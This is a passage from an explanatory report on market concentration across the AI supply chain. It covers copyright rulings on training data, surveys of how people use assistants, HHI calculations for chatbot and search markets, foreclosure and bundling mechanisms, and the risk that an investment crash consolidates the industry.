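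The value of these licences depends on whether developers need permission at all. In the United States, that depends on *fair use*, a rule that allows some copying without consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Two California judges ruled for developers in June 2025 (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). On 23 June, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books and could scan print copies it had bought, but he did not excuse its downloading of books from pirate sites. Anthropic settled the claims over those downloads for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

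On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He added that copying books without permission to train models will often be illegal.

The first federal appeals ruling reached the opposite result, on narrower facts. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a competing search tool on the legal database Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, partly because it damaged a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the California rulings, in which both judges declined to count lost licence fees as harm. The appeals court noted that ROSS's tool could not write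 new text, so the decision doesn't settle the question for chatbots.

The court opinions were free to copy, but ROSS lost over its use of Thomson Reuters's summaries, which Thomson Reuters was also using to train its own AI search products. In this case, copyright protected an established organiser of legal knowledge against a newcomer.

The largest open question is whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September 2026 to rule that its training was, in a case brought by the New York Times and others. Three days earlier, the United States (2026) had told the same court that a mistaken ruling on fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress and American prosperity. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the government treats copying during training separately from any passages a model later reproduces.

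Requiring developers to buy licences for training data would not clearly disperse control, and neither would letting them train without licences. If licences are required, the richest developers can pay for them but many start-ups can't. If they aren't, a newcomer can train on any book it can afford to buy and scan, but publishers lose most of their power to withhold their books.

### Does data compound into a lasting advantage?

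When an assistant has more users, its developer collects more records of where its answers fail. Training on those records improves the answers, which attracts more users. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a wider loop in which big technology firms use their computing power and private data to build better models, which generate more data for the next ones. For a developer's lead to last, the records must improve its model by more than rivals can gain in other ways. Gambacorta and Shreeti doubt that this holds everywhere and expect diminishing returns in some uses. For example, the first thousand complaints about medical answers may reveal most of the common faults, so that the next million largely repeat them.

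The history of chatbots counts against the strong form of the claim. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google had more than twenty years of search queries, while OpenAI had no search engine, mail service or social network. By 2024 ChatGPT had 60 percent of the chatbot market. Gambacorta and Shreeti list OpenAI and Anthropic beside Google DeepMind and Meta as the dominant model developers. ChatGPT's lead in user records then did not keep out DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained a competitive model at a much lower cost than GPT-4. A start-up can also use the same feedback to catch up once it has some users, according to *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a summary that the economist Gans had the model Claude write from his survey paper.

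Newcomers can also make *synthetic data*, which is training examples written by another model. In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori and colleagues at Stanford started with 175 hand-written tasks and used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples from them for less than $500. They then trained a small Meta model on these examples to make a working assistant. The method works best for mathematics and programming, because software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. It can't supply facts that the first model never learned, and repeated training on machine-written text can make a model worse.

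Alpaca also shows how cheaply one developer can copy another's post-training. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Such copying weakens the leading developer's advantage, but the copier depends on access to the leader's models, which the leader can try to cut off. The copier's model may also emphasise and refuse the same things as the leader's, in which case the added competition would not provide an independent view.

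This evidence suggests that user records help a developer but haven't kept rivals out of general question-answering. Private data seems to give a more lasting advantage when an assistant uses it to answer a particular person. Synthetic text can't replace ten years of someone's mail, and a rival can get that mail only if both the person and the mail provider allow it.

### Whose languages and records are missing

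Copying and synthetic data are also of little help for languages with few written texts, because the first model couldn't learn those languages well either. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that English made up 93 percent of the words in the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Developers have since trained on more text in other languages, but few makers of leading models publish the proportions. Unwritten languages, oral histories and undigitised archives are harder to include because someone has to record or scan them first.

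Common Crawl covers only part of the web even in a country where the web is well developed. Lawenda drew 10,000 Slovak domains at random from the national registry. Of these, 7,787 responded, but only 2,254 of the 10,000 appeared in Common Crawl's records for July to September 2026. Some of the missing sites may contain almost nothing, while others had blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

Many parties influence what gets left out of training data. Common Crawl decides where to send its crawler, platforms refuse crawlers on their customers' behalf, and publishers choose whom to license their work to. Developers then filter what remains by language and quality, usually without publishing their full criteria. Speakers of a language that a developer filters out may never learn that anyone made that decision, whereas the editors of a journal that MEDLINE rejects know which library turned it down.

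## Through which services do people now get their knowledge?

A company that decides how an AI assistant answers can affect only the people who read those answers. In six countries, about half of adults now use an assistant every week, up from a third a year earlier. Most of them still use a search engine too, which increasingly shows AI answers above the links.

### Trying AI, using it weekly and using nothing else

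Since 2024, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford has asked similar questions of people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway in *Generative AI and News Report 2026* and surveyed about 2,000 people per country in August and September. The table combines their results for the original six countries with figures from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) and ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026).

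| Share of adults in six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever used a standalone AI system | 40% | 61% | – |
| Used one in the past week | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use one daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used one for information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used one for news in the past week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The first row is a poor guide to how much people depend on these systems. In 2025, only a little over half of the people who had ever tried such a system had used one in the past week, and even fewer had used one to find information. The survey probably overstates use somewhat, because YouGov ran it online and people who answer online questionnaires tend to be comfortable with the internet.

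Hardly anyone depends on AI alone for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of respondents in the institute's larger annual survey, which covers 48 markets, used chatbots for news each week, but only 1 percent called AI their main source. People who use nothing else must be rarer still. The share who rely on AI alone could be higher for health, schoolwork or advice, since people use assistants for information roughly four times as often as for news.

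American figures are similar. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. About half used chatbots, a quarter used them daily and roughly four in ten used them to search for information. About three-quarters of those aged 65 and over never used them. Most non-users had no plans to start within a year.

Results for news vary more because researchers ask about different periods. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* found that 21 percent of UK adults had used an AI service for news in the past month. In the United States, ECO reports, 12 percent had done so in the past week. That share is similar to the weekly online reach of CNN or the New York Times. Of the news brands the institute tracks, only Yahoo! and Fox News reach more Americans online.

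Many people also read AI answers without opening an assistant. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57 percent across the nine countries had seen an AI answer or summary in a search engine in the past week. In the Pew survey, 60 percent of US adults said they read such summaries. Another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had, so surveys may undercount this use.

### How concentrated are the assistants?

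Sensor Tower, a company that estimates the use of apps and websites, gives ChatGPT 46.4 percent of the world market for assistants in May 2026. In Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, the other shares are 27.7 percent for Gemini, 10.3 for Claude, 3.3 for Grok, 3.2 for DeepSeek, 2.8 for Perplexity, 2.5 for Meta AI and 1.6 for Microsoft Copilot. Squaring and adding these shares gives the HHI:

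2,153 + 767 + 106 + 11 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 3 = 3,064

The remaining 2.2 percent could add at most 5 points. This market is therefore about as concentrated as one with three equal firms, and well above the US threshold of 1,800. It was more concentrated in December 2024, when ChatGPT had 65.3 percent and Gemini 18.2, which gives 4,595 points before counting any other service.

These shares are proportional to each service's monthly users (1.11 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude), so someone who uses two assistants counts twice. The figures are outside estimates, not the companies' own counts. DeepSeek is the only Chinese assistant on the list, and the figures are of little use for China. The leading assistant also varies by country. In September 2026, Gemini had slightly more web visits than ChatGPT in Italy, and DeepSeek had 73 percent of visits to seven large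 assistants in China, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

Counting visits instead of users gives a very different result. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* gives shares of web traffic for February 2026, including 61.7 percent for ChatGPT and 24.4 percent for Gemini. The HHI for these shares is about 4,440. The marketing firm Graphite also counted sessions in mobile apps. It estimated that ChatGPT had over 81 percent of all sessions with six assistants in September 2026 and that no rival reached 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). ChatGPT's share alone would contribute more than 6,561 points to the HHI, and the five rivals could add fewer than 200.

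Dividing Graphite's session counts by Sensor Tower's user counts gives about 55 sessions per user per month for ChatGPT and about 13 for its five rivals. Part of that gap may come from combining two firms' methods, or from use of Gemini inside other Google products that neither firm counts. If the gap is roughly right, many people have a second assistant that they seldom open, and sessions are a better measure than user counts of whose answers people read.

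All of these scores are far above the 1,150 that Akimitsu computed from developers' traffic on the routing service OpenRouter. That traffic consists of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A single program that rewrites software all night can use more tokens than thousands of people asking about ibuprofen. Its developer can also compare prices and switch models by changing a setting, whereas a person has more reason to stay with a familiar app that holds their past conversations.

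### What changes when search is included

Someone with a factual question can ask an assistant or a search engine, so there is a good case for counting them as one market. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* estimates that there are 56 percent as many AI sessions as search sessions worldwide. Many of those AI sessions involve writing or programming, and the figure falls to 28 percent when only the ones that resemble a search are counted.

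For every 100 search sessions there are 28 comparable AI sessions. If Google has 90 of the search sessions and ChatGPT has four-fifths of the AI sessions, their shares of the combined 128 are about 70 percent and 17.5 percent, which gives an HHI of about 5,250. If all AI sessions are counted, not just the comparable ones, the HHI falls to about 4,150. Both results leave out smaller services and Google's Gemini sessions.

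| What is counted | Date | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' traffic on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
| Monthly users of assistants | May 2026 | 46% (ChatGPT) | about 3,060 |
| Web visits to assistants | February 2026 | 62% (ChatGPT) | about 4,440 |
| Web and app sessions with assistants | September 2026 | 81% (ChatGPT) | at least 6,560 |
| Search sessions and search-like AI sessions | illustration | 70% (Google) | about 5,250 |

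Adding search raises the index based on users, lowers the one based on sessions, and puts Google in first place instead of OpenAI. The market is highly concentrated by the US standard on all four consumer measures, but which company a regulator should worry about depends on the measure.

### Defaults

A default is what people get if they don't choose. A phone maker decides which assistant opens when the owner holds down a button. A browser maker decides which search engine handles searches typed into the address bar, and the search company decides whether an AI answer appears above the links. Users can often change these settings, but they have to know that an alternative exists, find the setting and think the change is worth the effort. Google has paid Apple and others billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine, a practice central to the US court judgment against its search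 monopoly.

People use AI mainly because it is convenient, so small savings of effort matter. Simon reports that 64 percent of respondents gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using it, while only 21 percent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would help power a new version of Siri, the assistant that Apple puts on every iPhone. Siri remains the default assistant and Apple keeps its direct relationship with the user, while Google supplies much of the underlying technology. A person who asks Siri about ibuprofen may not know that Google trained the model. Her question also wouldn't count towards Gemini's share if that share were measured by visits to Google's own app, so the market for assistants could look more divided than the market for the models behind them.

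Employers often choose which AI service people use in office software. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel. ECO reports that 9 percent of respondents had access to a paid AI system through work or school. Meta puts its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Across the nine countries, 21 percent of people had come across AI in social networks or messaging apps in the past week, and 25 percent on a phone, tablet or computer.

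Good placement hasn't guaranteed success. Copilot and Meta AI have some of the best placement in the industry, yet Sensor Tower puts their combined market share at about 4 percent. ChatGPT took the lead without such placement, and Claude, which also had none, roughly quadrupled its users in the five months to May 2026.

Sensor Tower's figures may undercount embedded assistants, though. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 17 percent of US adults said they used Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI, compared with 6 percent for Claude. Defaults are probably most effective in search, where users don't have to pick an assistant. Google's AI Overviews appear on nearly four in ten US searches, according to Similarweb figures in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*.

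### Fewer visits to the sources

The Pew Research Center followed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Libnanews' *Quand l’IA répond à la place du moteur, qui paie l’information ?* notes that Pew reconstructed the results pages a month later, when some may have changed, and that certain kinds of question trigger summaries more often than others. Someone looking up the boiling point of water might not click a result even without a summary, so the study can't show that summaries caused the whole difference.

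When researchers ask people what they would do, the gap is much smaller. In a study by DJB Strategies and Ipsos, described in Press Gazette's *Google may buy publishers time*, 41 percent said they would click at least one news link on an ordinary Google page, compared with 37 percent in Google's conversational AI Mode and 26 percent in ChatGPT. People may overestimate how often they follow links. The questions also covered only the kinds of search that matter most to UK publishers, including politics and celebrity news.

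Publishers' traffic from Google search fell by about a third during 2025, and news executives expect it to fall a further 43 percent within three years. Santamato (2026), in *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo*, presents the 43 percent as a calculation of the effect of AI summaries, but it's an average of executives' expectations and so weaker evidence. Total visits to news sites fell only 5 percent over a year, according to Similarweb, since many readers still arrive directly or from social media. The Reuters Institute notes that Google also doesn't show AI Overviews for some searches about breaking news.

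The visits that assistants do send to websites can drop suddenly. In a set of websites tracked by Search Engine Land, referrals from ChatGPT fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in a single month in late 2025, while referrals from other assistants stayed about the same. The likely cause was a change to the model. Publishers had no say in this change or in an earlier one, which halved ChatGPT traffic to many sites because the model began to favour Wikipedia and Reddit.

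Wikipedia is losing readers even though it is a favoured source. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 percent from the same months of 2024. It found the fall only after it got better at detecting bots, some of which it had counted as people. The foundation attributed the fall to both AI answers and young people's preference for social video, so the share due to AI is unknown. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Volunteers usually begin as readers who notice a mistake and see an edit button beside it, which an assistant's answer doesn't have. The foundation's figure doesn't show that the number of editors has fallen.

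### Why weaker sources matter for checking an answer

Suppose a town's only newspaper closes because too few people visit its site. An assistant can still answer questions about the town council, but its only source may be the council's own press releases. A reader who follows the link will find that the answer matches its source, but she can't learn what the council left out because no reporter attended the meeting. People can correct an answer only if someone has established the facts independently of the assistant and the people it quotes.

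The loss won't be equal for all sources. The BBC doesn't depend on clicks for its income, and Ofcom found that its news reached 80 percent of UK adults in a month. A publisher with a licensing deal can earn money from an AI assistant that sends it no readers. Small specialist sites and local papers are more exposed because they depend on advertising or subscriptions that begin with a visit, and AI companies have less reason to negotiate with them individually.

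### Trust, checking and second opinions

Most people don't say they trust chatbots. In the Digital News Report, 20 percent of respondents trusted news from them, compared with 37 percent who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44 percent among people who used them and 17 percent among non-users, whom an assistant could influence least. Simon and his colleagues found much higher trust when they asked people about their own use. Of those who used AI for factual questions, 75 percent trusted the answers, as did 72 percent of those who used it for news.

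In 27 markets, 4 percent of all respondents said that they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9 percent used chatbots for news, so this is over two-fifths of users, although the figures are rounded and people may overstate how often they click through. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search or social media to say that they clicked to verify something. But a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot whether a source is reliable. When they do, the assistant's developer influences both the answer and the judgement of sources that might contradict it.

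People also move between services. Simon and colleagues found that weekly users of AI use about two systems on average, and EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports that 95 percent of ChatGPT's users also use Google. Some people leave a service for political reasons. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose around the time of OpenAI's reported partnership with the US Department of Defense in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. However, a second service is a separate check only if a different company runs it. Someone who checks a Gemini answer on Google may read a summary that another Gemini model wrote.

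The same caution applies to the number of news sources. Ofcom estimates that UK adults come across about 12 a month. But 73 percent get news through search engines, social networks, AI tools and other intermediaries, while only 57 percent go directly to publishers' sites and apps. Search engines are losing some use to AI assistants. Among people who use generative AI, the share who say they now use search engines less is 13 percentage points higher than the share who say they use them more. For news sites, the difference is 3 points.

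## Does control of one layer give control of the next?

A strong position in one layer doesn't automatically extend to the next. ASML has no competitor in its own layer, yet it has no say in what any popular assistant tells people. Google, by contrast, designs chips, crawls the web, trains models and handles most of the world's searches. The second step in the argument therefore needs a mechanism to explain how control spreads between layers, and economists have described several. Most of them increase a firm's power to withhold or reduce the number of its competitors. Power to steer what people are told has come mainly from combining a model with a service that people already use.

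### Why large developers tend to get larger

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, split a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Adapting the model to a field such as medicine adds a smaller fixed cost. Running it costs comparatively little per answer. If F is the total fixed cost, q the number of answers and c the cost of producing one more, the average cost of an answer is:

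F/q + c

Suppose the fixed cost is $1 billion and each answer costs a further tenth of a cent. A developer that supplies 100 billion answers spends 1.1 cents on each, while one that supplies 10 billion spends 10.1 cents. The larger firm can set a price that would ruin the smaller one. It can also sell the same model for proofreading, programming and health advice, which spreads the fixed cost further.

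Scarce talent adds to this advantage. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a company that has chips can hire them more easily, and newcomers have to pay more to hire them away. Control of computing power can therefore become an advantage in developing models even if no one refuses to sell to competitors.

Korinek and Vipra worry that such forces could cause *market tipping*, in which a market with many competitors ends up with one or very few. They compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, where years of heavy losses ended in a shake-out. Both have large fixed costs and users who are reluctant to switch. Network effects are weaker in AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins.

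The number of developers the market can support is hard to predict because it depends on both market size and the cost of keeping up. If each developer must spend F to keep up, and the whole market yields M after running costs, at most M/F developers can cover their costs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading systems roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. If F keeps growing at that rate, M must also triple each year to support the same number of developers. If M only doubles, that number falls by a third each year. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether M or F will grow faster.

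They also describe a feedback loop that online platforms did not have. A developer whose unreleased models are better at programming than its competitors' models can build the next version sooner. Its lead would then widen unless further progress became harder too quickly. This mechanism is the most likely to produce a single dominant developer, but it is also the most speculative.

### When refusing to supply a rival pays

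Foreclosure is a more deliberate route. Take a cloud company that runs its own assistant and also rents computers to a competing one. If it stops serving the competitor, it loses the profit on the rent and gains only from users who move to its own product. Write u for the profit on the rent per user of the competing assistant, v for the profit per user of its own assistant, and d for the share of users who would move across. Refusal pays if:

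d × v > u

If the company makes $2 of profit per user from the rent and $6 from its own assistant, it gains from cutting off the competitor only if more than a third of the competitor's users switch to its assistant. Hardly any will if the competitor can rent computers elsewhere. ASML and TSMC could make a far more serious threat to cut off customers, because those customers have no other supplier. But neither company runs an assistant, so neither would win users by carrying out the threat, and the motive would have to come from a government.

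Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, could use that position to stifle OpenAI while building competing models. OpenAI avoided most of this threat by finding other suppliers. By April 2026 the partnership was no longer exclusive, according to a report that Cen and colleagues collected for their map of the AI supply chain, although Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

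Bundling, or selling two products together, happens at a layer closer to the reader. A worker whose employer already pays for Microsoft Office gets Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, at no visible extra cost, so a separate assistant must be enough better to justify the price of its subscription. Even so, Copilot has only a small share of the market.

Joining layers can also benefit customers. When a chip designer, a cloud company and a developer each add a profit margin, the user pays all three. A single owner has reason to charge less, because a lower final price raises sales at every layer. A firm may integrate to cut its costs and also gain the ability to exclude others, so competition authorities can't infer its intentions from its ownership of several layers alone.

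### Will AI favour central decisions?

The mechanisms so far concern the market for AI. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI would also concentrate control in the rest of the economy. They start from a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could run an economy because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. For instance, a café manager knows what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but she couldn't write down much of what she knows.

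Their model has a headquarters and several local managers. Whoever owns an asset can still use it if negotiations fail, so they have more reason to invest effort in it. In the model, it is better for the manager to own the café as long as her knowledge can't be separated from her. Headquarters can't use the ovens well without her, and taking them away would give her less reason to learn what customers want.

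AI could change this in two ways. Software can extract local knowledge from sales records, transcripts and sensors, so that headquarters can own it. Headquarters can also process far more information at once. For N similar cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate K at a time, central ownership produces more value if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on extra effort, and α is the share of that return that a manager could achieve without headquarters. With ten cafés and α at 0.2, central ownership wins if λ is above about 2.5 when headquarters can handle five cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, a λ of 1.24 is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also win at lower values.

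The evidence for this is suggestive. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Most of that rise came before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim only that the trend is consistent with their theory.

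They also set out conditions for the opposite result. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a nurse notices in a patient's face. Models do worse on rare cases with little data, and delays in communication give an advantage to people on site. People may want a human judge or doctor, and the law may require one. If headquarters' own knowledge becomes easy to copy, local owners may be able to manage without headquarters. An open-weight model could do this for a small clinic that once depended on a distant specialist.

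The theory suggests why firms and governments would want to hand their local knowledge to a central system. But it is about who should own productive assets, so it doesn't show that a chip company will come to control an AI assistant. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that a firm that gains economic power while also running search and summaries becomes a gatekeeper of public debate.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

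Large suppliers have also bought stakes in the companies they supply. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and OpenAI has committed to buying a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nvidia invested in xAI, which develops the Grok assistant and runs a supercomputer on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Part of the money returns to the investor as sales, so critics call such deals circular. These deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because the supplier is helping to pay for the orders it receives.

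A supplier that buys a stake in a customer may gain influence over it, but often less than the size of the investment suggests. ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the French developer Mistral and got an advisory seat on a strategy committee. The customer can also impose terms. In October 2024 OpenAI asked its new investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its competitors, according to Korinek and Vipra. Nvidia still joined xAI's funding round in January 2026.

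Long-term purchase contracts may bind a developer more tightly than shares do. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* reports that Anthropic disclosed $657 billion of infrastructure deals when it filed to go public, and that it cannot cancel $498 billion of them. If that is right, Anthropic must pay for the computers even if it never uses them. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud companies are best placed to profit because every developer that wants a bigger model has to rent more of their machines. The institute campaigns against the power of large technology firms, but this argument does not depend on those firms having hostile intent.

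### A map of 9,700 organisations

Cen and colleagues tried to record all such ties. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google for each one, month by month from November 2022, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". They then ran each document through a language model twice to extract every relationship between two organisations, with its type and direction. Of the 50 relationships they checked by hand, they confirmed 45, couldn't check the sources of four and found one error, a deal marked as proposed that had already gone ahead.

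After removing rarely mentioned names, the researchers had 4,520 actors and about 37,000 ties. Google had the most ties (1,345), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same companies connect clusters that otherwise have few links to each other, which the researchers treat as a sign of a chokepoint. In computing hardware, Nvidia had 165 neighbours outside its own cluster, and AMD came next with 48. Among models, the lead was much narrower. OpenAI had 213 such neighbours, Google 177 and Anthropic 168.

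These rankings partly reflect where the search began. All fifteen of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 starting points. ASML and TSMC were not, and neither is in the top fifteen, although losing either would do far more damage than losing Snowflake, a data company that ranks eighth. The searches also used only English terms and a San Francisco location, and in press releases companies tend to publicise new partnerships more than the end of old ones. About four-fifths of the ties appear in only one document each.

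A second method ranks organisations by the direction of supply instead of the number of ties. It puts TSMC furthest upstream, and puts US federal agencies and the US military near the bottom because they mostly buy. This is accurate for goods and services but misleading about power, since the US government can forbid TSMC's customers to sell to China.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The share of ties held by the top tenth of companies has grown, which supports this, but so has the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI, which suggests that concentration is falling. Their HHI is also calculated from documented ties rather than sales, so it isn't comparable with the scores for chips or assistants. The map is most useful for showing who deals with whom, and it can't show what would happen if one of those companies stopped dealing with the others.

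### Four combinations compared

| Combination | Power to withhold | Power to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's chips, data, models and search | Yes, over computing power and search traffic | Yes, through Gemini and search |
| SpaceX, xAI and X | Some, over posts on X and rented computers | Yes, but mostly held before the merger |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Some, limited by copies held elsewhere | Only over which models are easy to find |
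| OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor | Yes, for OpenAI | A little, for SpaceX |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the best example of one owner across the chain. Its researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, but according to Korinek and Vipra, the popularity of chatbots surprised both of its AI laboratories. Google's chips and data didn't stop ChatGPT from getting ahead. Control of search helped Google much more, because it could show AI answers to people who already used its search engine. In October 2025 the UK competition authority gave Google a special status for firms with entrenched market power, which covers AI Overviews and AI Mode.

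Google also earns money from its competitors. It has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and the two appear together in 44 of the 48 months that Cen and colleagues covered. Google signed a $10 billion cloud contract with Meta. If Google cut off either company, it would lose a large customer, and that customer could go to another cloud provider.

xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX now owns a social network, the model that answers questions on it (Grok), the posts that help to train the model and a growing cloud business. Elon Musk already controlled both X and xAI, so the mergers added little to his power to steer, but they gave xAI access to SpaceX's money and infrastructure. Grok has a small share of the assistant market, though that figure may not count people who read its answers on X. SpaceX also reportedly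 has a contract to supply computing to Anthropic, which gives it some power to withhold computing from a competitor.

Hugging Face runs the main public site for sharing open-weight models and datasets, and researchers have counted two million models on it. In 2024, eight large technology companies had a stake in Hugging Face, including Nvidia and its competitors AMD and Intel. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the whole company and had promised to leave it open. As owner, Nvidia could remove models, charge for downloads or make the site's software work best on its own chips. It couldn't recall copies already downloaded, and other sites could host them. Nvidia could also decide which models appear first in a search, but it would gain no influence over the models' outputs. The site also hosts Cen and colleagues' map of the industry, which ranks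 Nvidia second.

A promise of openness may not last. In a Brookings article summarised by PYMNTS, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that technology firms have repeatedly used openness to grow and then closed their systems to protect their position. Nvidia has one reason to stay open, since freely available models give more people a use for its chips.

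The fourth case is the plainest example of withholding. Software developers use Cursor to write code with help from several companies' models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI sells a competing product, Codex, and some of Cursor's users might move to it, so the condition for profitable refusal could well hold. Cursor can still offer other companies' models, which limits the damage. SpaceX can now choose which model Cursor's users see first, which could favour Grok. Neither company gained any say over what the public reads. But a start-up that builds a search engine or a medical assistant on a rented model also risks losing access if a competitor of the model's owner buys the start-up.

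### Why no developer has stayed ahead

The lead in models has not so far settled with whoever had the most chips or data, as it should have if control passed easily from one layer to the next. Korinek and Vipra found GPT-4 well ahead of other models in September 2023, but fourteen months later sixteen developers had surpassed its original version. In March 2024 Anthropic briefly led a popular ranking based on users' votes, and in August Google overtook OpenAI before OpenAI took the lead back. By that November, users would have preferred the top model's answer to the second's only about 55 percent of the time. xAI reached third place within seventeen months of its founding, so a rich enough newcomer could still catch up.

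The pattern was still in place in July 2026. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* described the leading models as very similar in quality and their leads as short-lived, and it reported discounts of up to 75 percent. Low prices are good for users, but they don't prove that competition will last, because, as the article notes, a company may sell at a loss if it expects to dominate once its competitors have given up.

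Open-weight models make such domination harder to achieve. They have usually trailed the best closed models by months, a delay that hardly matters for a question about ibuprofen. *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (Bloomberg Opinion, 2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models made up over a third of business use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. If a developer withdrew its closed model, many customers could switch to an open-weight one with a modest loss of quality.

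This protection depends on companies continuing to give away new models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it had started late and earned its money from advertising. A company in a stronger position might decide otherwise. Meta's licence excluded firms with more than 700 million monthly users, so its largest competitors couldn't freely use the models.

Competition among models also divides power over readers less than it seems to. ChatGPT kept its lead in users while other models overtook it in quality. Bloomberg Opinion concludes that power is moving to Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which can profit whichever model a customer picks. If so, cheap, interchangeable models would weaken the model layer but leave distribution and computing power as concentrated as before.

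### What a crash could do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse in AI investment could let the dominant firms absorb their competitors unless regulators act first. He cites the American railways as a precedent. Construction spending peaked at nearly 5 percent of national output in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026), and a financial panic followed in 1873. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts how bankers reorganised the failed lines, and how by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track.

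The comparison is plausible because Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have profitable older businesses to fall back on, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't. Bloomberg Opinion puts those two companies' expected spending on computing at $1.3 trillion through 2030. A stronger firm can also absorb a weaker one without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising training costs were a major factor in that deal and two similar ones.

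A crash would also hurt the likely buyers, because the cloud companies have invested billions in the developers and count them among their largest customers. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Krugman reported in November 2026 that shares in the biggest data-centre owners had fallen 27 percent from their peak, though he wasn't sure this was a turning point. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator expects a crash to give lawmakers a chance to pass reforms. He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that they should prepare now.

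Anyone can keep running an open-weight model after its developer goes bankrupt, whereas railway track was useful only to its owner. Princeton CITP suggests that these models could support new products after a crash. But the models would gradually go out of date, and the surviving firms would be the most able to pay for training replacements.

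## How can owners and governments decide what a model says?

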